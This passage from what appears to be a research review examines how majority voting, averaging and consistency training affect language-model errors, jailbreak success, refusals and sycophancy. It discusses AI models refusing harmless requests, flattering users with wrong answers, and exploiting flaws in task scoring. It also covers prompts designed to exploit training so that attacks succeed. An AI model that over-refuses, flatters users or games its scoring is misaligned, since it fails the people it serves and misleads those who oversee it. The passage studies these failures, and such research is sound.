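Paraphrasing can defeat an attack without deleting it. Ji and colleagues examined 100 paraphrased attacks and found that 83 of the nonsense strings had become readable instructions, for example about tone or format, and only 17 had disappeared. Even so, on Vicuna this type of attack succeeded only 20 percent of the time after one paraphrase and 12 percent after a vote. The attacks evidently depended largely on their exact characters, and the model usually refused when the same idea appeared in plain words.

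The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to run the missing test, a vote over many answers to the unaltered attack prompt. If refusals win, the model was already disposed to refuse that prompt, but if harmful answers win, any success with altered copies depends on the alteration. A second test would alter only the attacker's added text in some copies and only the underlying request in others. If the attack fails only when the added text changes, the defense works by damaging that text.

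An experiment without an attacker would be more informative about values. Cao and colleagues and Wind and colleagues used this design, but on questions of fact. Most jailbreak tests use requests that the model reliably refuses when they are worded plainly, so they include few cases where the model's own answer varies. Larsen found many such cases among plain requests to small models, especially about copyright. A researcher could estimate how often a model refuses each of these requests, add harmless requests that also draw mixed answers, and then apply voting to a new set of answers. The new set is necessary because chance variation in the first would otherwise make voting look more effective than it is.

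If voting strengthens existing dispositions, refusals should become more common on requests that the model refused more than half of the time and less common on the others, whether or not the request is harmful. If a smoothing defense instead raised refusals on both groups, that would suggest that altering the prompts had made the model more cautious in general, perhaps because it refuses text it can't interpret.

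## Which errors does aggregation leave in place?

Averaging leaves a systematic error in place, and voting can make it more frequent. Researchers have looked for both effects mostly on factual questions, where they can use an answer key to identify errors. The evidence closest to values comes from a study in which models predicted how real people had voted.

### Variance falls and bias stays

Hägele and colleagues ran the cleanest test. They sampled 320 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In each answer, the model gave a probability for every option. The researchers averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers and compared ten groups of each size. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, but the bias, or systematic error, didn't change.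 The experiment can't show whether voting would have made systematic errors more frequent, because it only tested averaging.

The paper's main measure is "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variance. For squared error, this is also the largest share that averaging could remove. If the share is *I*, the average of *E* independent answers keeps

1 − *I* + *I*/*E*

of the error of a single answer. With *I* at 0.6, averaging 32 answers leaves about 42 percent of the error, and nearly all of that is bias.

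The wider findings seem encouraging for aggregation. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but often more incoherent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In one example that comes close to values, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample to a question about disconnection.

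Error-incoherence is a ratio, though, so it can rise just because bias has fallen. If squared bias drops from 0.04 to 0.01 and variance from 0.04 to 0.02, incoherence rises from 50 to 67 percent while total error falls by more than half.

Hägele and colleagues also point out that bias has two sources. A model's average behavior can differ from its training objective, and the training objective can differ from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind. They worry that it would dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because the other parts of the error shrink as models improve. For example, if training rewarded a model for refusing too often, the unwanted refusals would be bias of this second kind.

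### Five runs, the same vote

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B the profiles of about 10,900 respondents to a US election survey and asked how each person had voted for president. The profiles covered race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Each model predicted each vote five times, and the majority prediction counted.

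Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 percent of respondents, so the majority vote almost always matched a single run. Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. For both models, the error for the worst-represented racial group was statistically indistinguishable between one run and five. Averaging Claude's five predictions instead of taking a vote changed the result for any group by at most 1.5 percentage points.

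Claude correctly predicted about 85 percent of individual votes in the 2020 election, but it understated men's support for the Democratic candidate by 8.5 to 10.6 points in the three elections the study covered. The gap it predicted between men and women was about three times the real one.

Even a perfect predictor could exaggerate such gaps. Suppose 60 percent of the men with a certain profile voted Republican. The best guess for each man is "Republican", but together those guesses predict that 100 percent did. If the model's runs split 60–40, one run per man would give roughly the right share, while a majority vote over many runs per man would push it to about 100 percent. Taking a majority vote for each person can therefore erase a minority within a group. This made little difference for Claude only because its runs hardly ever split.

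Changing the profiles had much more effect than repeating the question. Leaving out gender cut Claude's largest error for either gender from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and leaving out education cut its largest error for an education group from 10.9 to 3.9. But leaving out race raised the average error across racial groups from 4.3 to 6.1 points. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial community also raised the error for Native American respondents in the 2020 data from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although there were only 89 of them. These changes alter the question, so they can move the mean response, for better or worse.

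The study tests how faithfully a model represents other people's preferences. It says nothing directly about the model's own.

### Polling a model for the truth

In *Consensus is Not Verification* (titled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* in its ICML version), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes answers more truthful when there is no way to check them. They drew 25 answers to each yes-or-no question from each of five open models, and also pooled these into 125 votes per question. The abstract mentions five benchmarks, but the setup lists four: general knowledge, common sense, forecasts, and 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. No voting method consistently beat a single answer, even with 25 times as many answers.

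"No consistent gain" covers a mixture of small gains and losses:

| Model | General knowledge, one answer → vote | Expert questions, one answer → vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1% → 61.0% | 27.3% → 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.0% → 79.9% | 10.1% → 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.1% → 80.0% | 11.7% → 8.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.8% → 77.0% | 28.2% → 25.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.9% → 69.9% | 21.4% → 20.2% |

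On average, voting added 1.6 points on general knowledge and subtracted 0.9 points on the expert questions. These changes are consistent with the mathematics of majority voting, but they are far smaller than the margins of error, since one set had 100 questions and the other had 35. For single models, then, the study shows that voting left errors in place.

According to the abstract, voting "often amplifies shared misconceptions", which would mean that it makes errors more frequent. The best support comes from the expert questions, where votes that apparently pooled all five models were right on two out of 35 (5.7 percent), compared with an average of 19.7 percent for single answers.

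Voting changed little because the models' answers rarely varied. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 altered the most common answer in only 2.9 percent of cases. The models also tended to repeat the same wrong answer. On a set of mathematics problems, when a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65 to 87 percent of its mistakes.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often a model's answers strongly agree but are wrong, using 50 answers per question that students in a graduate course had sampled from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, at least 80 percent of the full model's answers agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), earlier work found that detectors based on consistency do worse than chance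 on errors that a model keeps repeating.

Some of these persistent errors depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56 percent of them. The same error can therefore be bias when the prompt is fixed and variance when the option order changes. But averaging over all orders doesn't necessarily give the right answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46 to 39 percent after shuffling, though the sample is too small to be sure the drop is real.

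Asking for several estimates in one reply is cheaper than making repeated calls. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this approach with models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each reply contained five estimates with weights, and a program averaged them. The estimates aren't independent, because the model writes each one after seeing the earlier ones. Jhang looked for familiar errors of judgment, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or by hindsight. Only one of the 45 tests fixed in advance showed an effect above the study's threshold for a meaningful size, and that effect was an increase in error.

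A later experiment tested the effect of asking the model for weights separately from the effect of averaging with them. Adding the request to the prompt widened the gap between answers to two framings of the same facts by 3.9 percentage points. Using the weights to combine estimates the model had already written left this error almost unchanged, moving the gap by less than 0.1 point.

### A vote that seemed to do great damage

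*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) reports the largest loss. It tested models as graders of simple algebra. A normal solution of 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5 starts by collecting the *x* terms. An unusual one might first double both sides to get 8*x* + 14 = 4*x* − 10, a valid but pointless step. The test set contained 1,080 solutions with such detours, of which a third were correct and the rest contained a mistake. The grader had to say whether the final answer solved the equation, whether every step was valid, and which step was the first mistake.

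| GPT-OSS 20B on unusual solutions | One answer | Vote of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the final answer correctly | 76.3% | 32.0% |
| Judges the validity of the steps correctly | 54.1% | 31.1% |
| Finds the first mistake, or correctly reports none | 24.1% | 35.1% |

Mazdarani and Toxtli attribute the losses to voting, which they say reinforces a rule that the model applies wrongly. Voting can do this in principle, but it can't explain most of the fall from 76.3 to 32.0 percent. The single answers came from deterministic decoding, as at temperature 0, while the seven votes came from sampling at temperature 0.3. If a vote of seven independent samples is right 32 percent of the time, the individual samples can be right at most about 46 percent of the time. This maximum occurs when every sample is right on some solutions and 29 percent of samples are right on each of the others. So voting can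 account for at most 14 of the 44 points, and the other 30 or more must come from the change in decoding or some other difference between the two runs.

The results also appear to include a real case of contradictory majorities. On the correct solutions, the vote found no first mistake 96 percent of the time but found all the steps valid only 19 percent of the time. The two results therefore contradicted each other on at least 77 percent of these solutions. Separate votes can produce this contradiction even when each of the seven replies is consistent. If three replies accept the solution and four object to four different steps, "invalid" wins by four to three, while "no mistake" gets more votes than any particular step. Badly formatted replies might also be a cause.

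Voting helped more after training had corrected Qwen3-14B's tendency to reject unfamiliar steps. Once the model had trained on examples of unusual solutions, voting raised its score for finding the first mistake from 44.9 to 81.7 percent.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

When repeated answers from one model share its errors, asking several models and taking a majority vote can still be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent.

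Whether majority voting helps depends on what it is compared with, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. The 15 models averaged 74.6 percent, and the vote beat 11 of them, so it would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But switching from Gemini to the vote would have increased the number of wrong answers from about 29 to 48.

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure may overstate the overlap, because a question that only one model missed would count as 100 percent. But shared errors help explain why the vote failed on 48 questions, even though all 15 models missed only five. One of those five asks when the criminal law's protection of life begins, and Manrique and colleagues attribute the failure to contested legal doctrine. On such a question, whether the models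 are wrong depends heavily on the answer key.

In a small exploratory check, Ding found similar overlap between models from different companies. Of the 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 (67 percent), compared with about 31 percent expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14 (71 percent), compared with 38 percent expected by chance. The overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller and could have been due to chance. A few of the questions may also have had faulty answer keys.

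Models can also agree for reasons other than shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. A simple shared habit, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string, could cause this. The equivalent for a moral question would be several models reacting to the same loaded word.

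### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every model in a group gives a wrong answer, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a right one. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, any vote, or any program that picks one model's answer, has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. This limit doesn't apply to averages of numbers. Estimates of 4 and 6 are both wrong when the truth is 5, but their average is right.

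Researchers usually report the error correlation between pairs of models, which can't reveal β. Consider two groups of three models, each answering four questions:

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is 0 in the first group and one quarter in the second. The limit doesn't predict how well a majority vote will do, either. In the first group, a vote gets only one question right, although perfect selection could get all four. In the second, a vote gets three right.

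Chen measured β on several kinds of task, with models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Task | Models | Best single model | Limit for any selection | Questions every model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

All 67 models failed together on 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. The counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, and newer models would probably miss fewer of these problems.

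The zero for science is largely due to the multiple-choice format. Chen took 79 of the science questions, removed the options and had the models answer freely, with a panel of models as graders. Ten of the questions then got no correct answer from any model. With only a few options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right option, if only by luck. A choice between refusing and helping has just two options, so a low β on such requests would be weak evidence about whether the models share a mistaken view. If 49 of 50 models wrongly refuse a harmless request, it counts as a success under β, but any majority vote will still produce a refusal.

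### When diversity does reduce error

Chen also found a case in which different models, chosen for similar accuracy, did better than repeated answers from the best one. Without that selection, weaker models outvoted the strong one. Across all 455 ways to choose three of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on an easier mix. Chen then chose six models of similar accuracy, and three-answer votes among them scored on average 2.7 points higher than three-answer votes among repeated samples from the single best model. The advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across the 60 ways of dividing up the samples. On mathematics it was smaller and not statistically significant.

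The correlations fit this result. Errors correlated at 0.80 between samples from the best model and at 0.42 between different models. By the formula for effective sample size, three samples from one model are equivalent to about 1.2 independent answers, and three from different models to about 1.6. Even an unlimited number of samples would be equivalent to only about 1.3 independent answers from one model, or 2.4 from different models. Choosing models from different companies made little difference on the hard questions, where the average correlation was 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different ones.

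Diverse models can make errors less frequent if the weak ones don't outnumber the strong ones on the questions where they disagree. Chen could arrange this because an answer key showed how accurate each model was. With moral verdicts, somebody would have to decide which ones are right before they could tell a weak model from one that holds a correct minority view.

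## How does aggregation interact with alignment training?

Alignment training adjusts a model's weights so that it behaves as its developers intend, for example by rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests. This shifts the model's mean response, and so determines whether it responds in a given way, such as refusing, more or less than half the time. Averaging several responses then reduces the scatter around that mean, while voting makes the majority response even more frequent. The effect of an improvement in training on the system's answers therefore depends on whether a vote follows it.

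Suppose 1,000 users send a request that a model should refuse. Training might raise one model's refusal rate from 45 to 60 percent and a better model's from 90 to 99 percent.

| Change in the refusal rate | Harmful answers without voting | Harmful answers with a vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 60% | 550 → 400 | 694 → 154 |
| 90% to 99% | 100 → 10 | under 1 → under 1 |

Without voting, the first improvement prevents 150 harmful answers and the second prevents 90. With a vote over 25 answers, the first prevents 540 and the second prevents almost none, because the vote already removes the lapses the second would have prevented.

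The second row applies to a model that refuses this request 90 percent of the time. If the model instead always refuses nine tenths of requests and never refuses the rest, its average is also 90 percent, but voting changes nothing. Training that makes the model refuse most of the rest then helps as much with voting as without it.

Voting can also hide damage caused by later training. If the model's single-response refusal rate falls from 99 to 70 percent, a system that takes the majority of 25 votes still refuses 98 percent of the time, so a developer who tests only the final output will miss most of the decline. A later fall in the single-response rate from 55 to 45 percent would cut the system's refusal rate from 69 to 31 percent.

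### Less variety to vote on

Alignment training changes how much a model's answers vary, as well as the average answer. A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety survives post-training in Olmo 3, a family of models with published weights from each training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning.

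Two versions of the model went through three stages of training: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. "Think", which reasons in writing before it answers, kept 38 percent of the original variety, and "Instruct", which answers directly, kept 34 percent. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93 percent on average. Think lost most of its variety while imitating examples that came from only two other models, and turning off its written reasoning didn't restore it.

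Part of this narrowing comes from removing mistakes. On grade-school math problems, the original model was right 56 percent of the time and Think was right 93 percent of the time. Yet both found the right answer at least once in 16 tries on nearly every problem. Training had made the right answer the usual one, which is also the purpose of taking a vote.

The loss was larger on questions of value. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78 percent of its variety. Its answers became similar in wording and subject, but on balance they still contradicted each other, whereas Instruct's no longer did. Similar-looking answers can therefore contain opposite verdicts, so a vote on the verdicts might still have an effect. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence.

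The general pattern fits the finding that frontier models rarely change their moral verdicts when asked again. If training has settled a disposition, a vote over repeated answers can correct little, because the answers are already either mostly right or mostly wrong.

### Using the winners as training labels

A developer can also train a model on the answers that win a vote among its own outputs. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does this with questions without an answer key.

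1. The model writes many answers to a question, typically 64.
2. A program extracts a short label from each answer, such as the final number in a math solution, and finds the most common label.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if its label matches the winner and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.
5. The updated model moves on to more questions, and the cycle repeats.

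Despite the name, TTRL is a form of training, because it changes the weights. To see where it leads, suppose there are only two kinds of answer and the model refuses with probability *r*. Let *V*ₙ(*r*) again be the probability that refusal wins a vote of *n*. The average update to the log-odds of refusing, log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), is then roughly proportional to

*r*(1 − *r*) · (2*V*ₙ(*r*) − 1).

This is positive when *r* is above one half and negative when *r* is below, so repeated updates push the refusal rate toward 1 or 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows more generally that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. With a finite number of votes, the less likely answer can also win by chance when the split is nearly even.

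TTRL would usually turn a model that refuses a request 60 percent of the time into one that always refuses it. A large vote at inference time has the same effect on the output, but it leaves the model's 60–40 split in place, so the split reappears in the output when someone switches the vote off.

### What happened to safety

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested how TTRL affects safety. They trained five small models on competition math questions mixed with adversarial prompts from one of three collections, using 60 adversarial prompts for every 100 math questions. They measured the attack success rate on other prompts from the same collection, with a separate model judging whether each answer was harmful. The first three columns of figures show this rate before and after training. The last two show math accuracy after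 training on math alone and after training on the mixtures.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts | Math only | Math with adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% |
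| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% |

Attack success fell in 13 of the 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behavior already dominates. The 12 cases that began below 50 percent fit this claim, since attack success rose in none of them. But harmful answers dominated in the others, so attack success should have risen in all three. It rose only for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and fell from 90 to 88 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 74 to 0 percent for Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

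The drop to 0 is hard to reconcile with the claim even if the model treated some prompts very differently from others. For the average to reach 74 percent, the model must have given harmful answers more than half the time on at least 48 percent of the prompts. By the dominance rule, harmful answers to those prompts should have become more frequent.

Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the program's use of each answer's last token as its label. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, so their labels match, while harmful answers end in many different ways and split their votes. Refusal can then win even when well under half of the answers are refusals. If so, TTRL reinforces the most common label, but that label may belong to the less common kind of behavior. Sorting the answers into refusals and harmful answers before the vote would test this directly. If the explanation is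 correct, attack success for Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the third collection should then rise instead of falling to 0.

Some of the apparent safety may be a loss of ability, since a model that gives stock replies to everything will also produce few harmful answers. Adding adversarial prompts lowered math accuracy in all 15 cases, by 1.5 to 14 points compared with training on math alone, even though the amount of math training was the same. In eight cases, the model ended up worse at math than it was before any training. Llama 3.2 1B often answered math questions with "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0."

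Training on math alone mostly changed attack success by only a few points. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B on WildJailbreak, where attack success fell from 35 to 5 percent. That drop is larger than the one in the table for the same model and benchmark, so the table's drop can't be attributed to the adversarial prompts.

Khattar and colleagues then replaced the adversarial prompts with 50 ordinary, harmless instructions. Attack success on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models, from 27 to 38 percent in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and from 4 to 20 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. They attribute this to TTRL rewarding the models for following instructions, which made them more willing to follow harmful ones too. A vote at inference time can't change later behavior in this way, because the answers to one question have no effect on the next. Prompts designed to exploit the training increased attack success on JailbreakV-28k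 even more, from about 1 to 45 percent in Llama 3 8B.

### When the winning label is wrong

Later work on TTRL focuses on wrong labels, mostly in mathematics. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. The model's modal answer may be wrong, or a different answer may win the sampled vote by chance. More votes reduce only the second kind of error, so the paper's bound on the trained model's error still includes the share of questions with a wrong modal answer.

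The proposed remedy is to make smaller changes to the weights when the vote was close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests. But it only addresses sampling errors, because it can't distinguish a large wrong majority from a large correct one unless someone can check the answer. If a model refuses a harmless request 95 percent of the time, this method would treat the refusal as one of its most reliable labels.

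*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives more weight to answers the model wrote with confidence. This raised Qwen3-8B's average math score from 58.2 percent with ordinary TTRL to 62.2 percent. The weighting can select a right answer that the model gives rarely but confidently, though it can't correct a confident mistake.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual math problems through training. Across three models, 44.5 percent of problems were solvable from the start and stayed that way. Only 0.7 percent went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6 percent got worse. The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, where 53.8 percent of the problems in one benchmark got worse. The model's overall score on that benchmark nevertheless rose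 from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that decline. Either the model still solved many of the "degraded" problems some of the time, or the score comes from an earlier point in training.

On the problems this model was getting wrong by the end of training, the right answer won about 58 percent of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer dominated the votes, the right one rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues reduce the damage by giving a small reward to common minority answers and by skipping updates on questions where a wrong answer seems to have become dominant. Voting at inference time doesn't need these safeguards because it leaves the minority answers in the model, where a better procedure could still find them.

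Agreement among a model's answers also becomes less informative once the model trains on it. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of answers matching the most common answer rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training with correct labels, but accuracy did not rise as fast as agreement. A developer who later uses vote shares to find uncertain answers would see near-unanimous votes on questions that the model gets wrong.

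### Training on the majority across rewordings

TTRL usually samples answers to one fixed text, but a training label can also come from a vote across rewordings. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2026), Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues give a model each question in 4 to 15 wordings and use the majority answer as the label for all of them, skipping any question without a strict majority. The method also pulls the model's answers on wordings where it is less confident toward its answers on wordings where it is confident and chose the majority answer.

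The tests covered 11 collections of language questions with fixed answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another. In Qwen 2.5 3B, agreement, the chance that two wordings of a question get the same answer, rose by 11.6 percentage points on average. F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the majority label alone raised agreement by 11.7 points, so the vote accounts for nearly all of that gain. Agreement also rose on most collections that the model hadn't trained on. The trained model needs only one call per question, while voting at inference time needs several.

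Agreement between wordings rose even where the labels were poor. On one task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Llama 3.2 3B's agreement rose from 59.5 to 65.1 percent while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. A model that wrongly refuses most wordings of a harmless request could likewise come to refuse it more consistently, but Hejabi and colleagues tested only questions with an answer key.

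### Training toward one trusted wording

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a model's response to a plain prompt as the standard for its response to an altered version. The altered version adds a jailbreak or a misleading cue, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, which can lead the model into sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the plain prompt and is then trained to give that answer to the altered one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal signals on the altered prompt to resemble those on the plain prompt.

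Training a model toward its answer to the plainest wording of a request can give the opposite result to training it toward the majority answer across wordings. Suppose a model refuses a plainly worded harmful request 95 percent of the time but refuses each of four disguised versions only 20 percent of the time. The model usually helps with four of the five wordings, so training on the majority answer would teach it to help with all five, while training toward the plain wording would teach it to refuse all five.

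The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The jailbreak and sycophancy figures come from separate training runs.

| | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
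| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Those requests were chosen because they looked harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer mistaken refusals. Irpan and colleagues also expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would reduce these refusals.

The method needs few labels but still depends on human judgment about values. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one. They warn that without this filtering, the same training could make a model consistently unsafe.

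### What if the plain answer is already wrong?

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested that risk on models deliberately trained to misbehave, using seven methods, including BCT and ACT, in 602 runs. Exploitation of flaws in a task's scoring fell in 63 percent of the relevant runs, and broad misbehavior caused by narrow harmful training fell in 72 percent. Sycophancy fell in only 25 percent. BCT raised it by 10 percentage points on average and ACT by 18.8 points.

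These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose models usually answered the plain prompt well before training. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on the plain prompt, so the training copied that fault. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary with the prompt and strengthens faults that are stable.

Their control experiment supports only half of this. Models trained on single answers of their own, without any comparison or selection, still exploited scoring flaws less in 70 percent of runs, so that improvement did not require consistency. Sycophancy did not rise in the control, which suggests that the consistency methods caused the increase. It also hardly rose in Llama models that had already gone through ordinary post-training, so the danger may be smaller for finished assistants. None of the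 seven methods was a simple majority vote over repeated answers.

Africa and Mani recommend testing safety both before and after consistency training. On a general test of harmful requests, the average harmful-compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

Even when the plain answer is right, the model may learn the wrong lesson. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint such as "I believe the answer is B", but correct hints lost about as much influence. The models had learned to give hints less weight without learning to judge them. This may be harmless for hints, which aren't evidence, but if the habit extended to relevant details, a model could ignore that a mother with dementia had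 asked her child to watch her email.

The training also worked much less well when the hint came at the end of the prompt instead of before the question, where the models had always seen it during training. With the hint at the end, ACT and a related method removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong hints. Gupta and colleagues also found that most of the remaining errors still passed through the same few model components as before training. A permanent change to the weights can therefore still leave the original mechanism in use.

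Rate matching, described in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), has a more modest goal than the other three methods. It trains a model to give the answer a hint suggests about as often with the hint as without it. If the hint suggests B, a model that chose B 30 percent of the time without the hint should still choose it about 30 percent of the time with it. This aims to preserve the model's disposition on the plain prompt, whereas training on vote winners pushes the rate toward 0 or 1.

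### Cost, permanence and the risk of a fixed error

| | Voting at inference time | Training on vote winners | Training toward a plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Extra calls for every question | Many sampled answers, then updates | One answer per plain prompt, then updates |
| Access to weights | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Undoing it | Switch off the vote | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights |
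| Wrong majority answer | Affects that question's output | Becomes a training label | Matters only if the plain answer is wrong |
| Effect on other questions | None | Possible, in either direction | Possible, in either direction |

Training can cost less than voting when a system answers many questions. The standard runs by Khattar and colleagues generated 128,000 answers, from 250 steps with eight questions per step and 64 answers per question. Voting over 25 answers generates 24 extra answers per question, so it would reach the same total after about 5,300 questions. The break-even point is later than that, because updating the weights and retesting the model also cost money. Training toward a plain wording needs far less data. Irpan and colleagues used between 830 and 1,330 examples for the jailbreak training and went through them once.

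A developer can undo the training by restoring old weights, but only if they notice the problem and have kept a copy. Restoring them also discards everything else the model has learned since the copy was saved.

The order of training and voting also matters. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer slightly more than half the time. If a developer first uses outside judgments to train it to give the right answer more than half the time, a majority vote then strengthens the correction. If the developer takes the vote first and trains the model on the winning answer, the training strengthens the mistake. Later training then has to correct a model that almost always gives the wrong answer, which is harder than correcting the original model.

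## What can be done when the answers disagree or cannot be voted on?

Voting only works when a program can count the answers, but people often ask chatbots for advice, essays and plans. Suppose a user with a job offer abroad and frail parents at home asks for a letter of advice. Ten samples will produce ten different letters, which cannot be averaged. The system therefore needs a judge, usually another program, that either groups the letters by what they recommend or scores them and picks the best. The result then depends on the judge's values as well as the model's.

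### Grouping and scoring

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) notes that methods for combining long outputs differ in what they count as agreement. A system can compare two computer programs by running them, but it has to compare two letters of advice by their meaning.

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, turn each candidate response into an embedding, group nearby embeddings, and return the response closest to the center of the largest group. This beat picking a response at random by up to 17 percentage points on math problems and 4 on programming, but by only about one point on a measure of summary quality. They also tested asking the language model to choose the most consistent response, but its results often got worse as the number of candidates grew. *PoTRE* (2026) uses a similar step for finance questions,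 in which a model reads 16 answers and writes what it takes to be the consensus.

None of these tests concerned values. Letters that recommend opposite choices can have similar wording, as Olmo 3's contradictory answers did, so they could end up in the same group.

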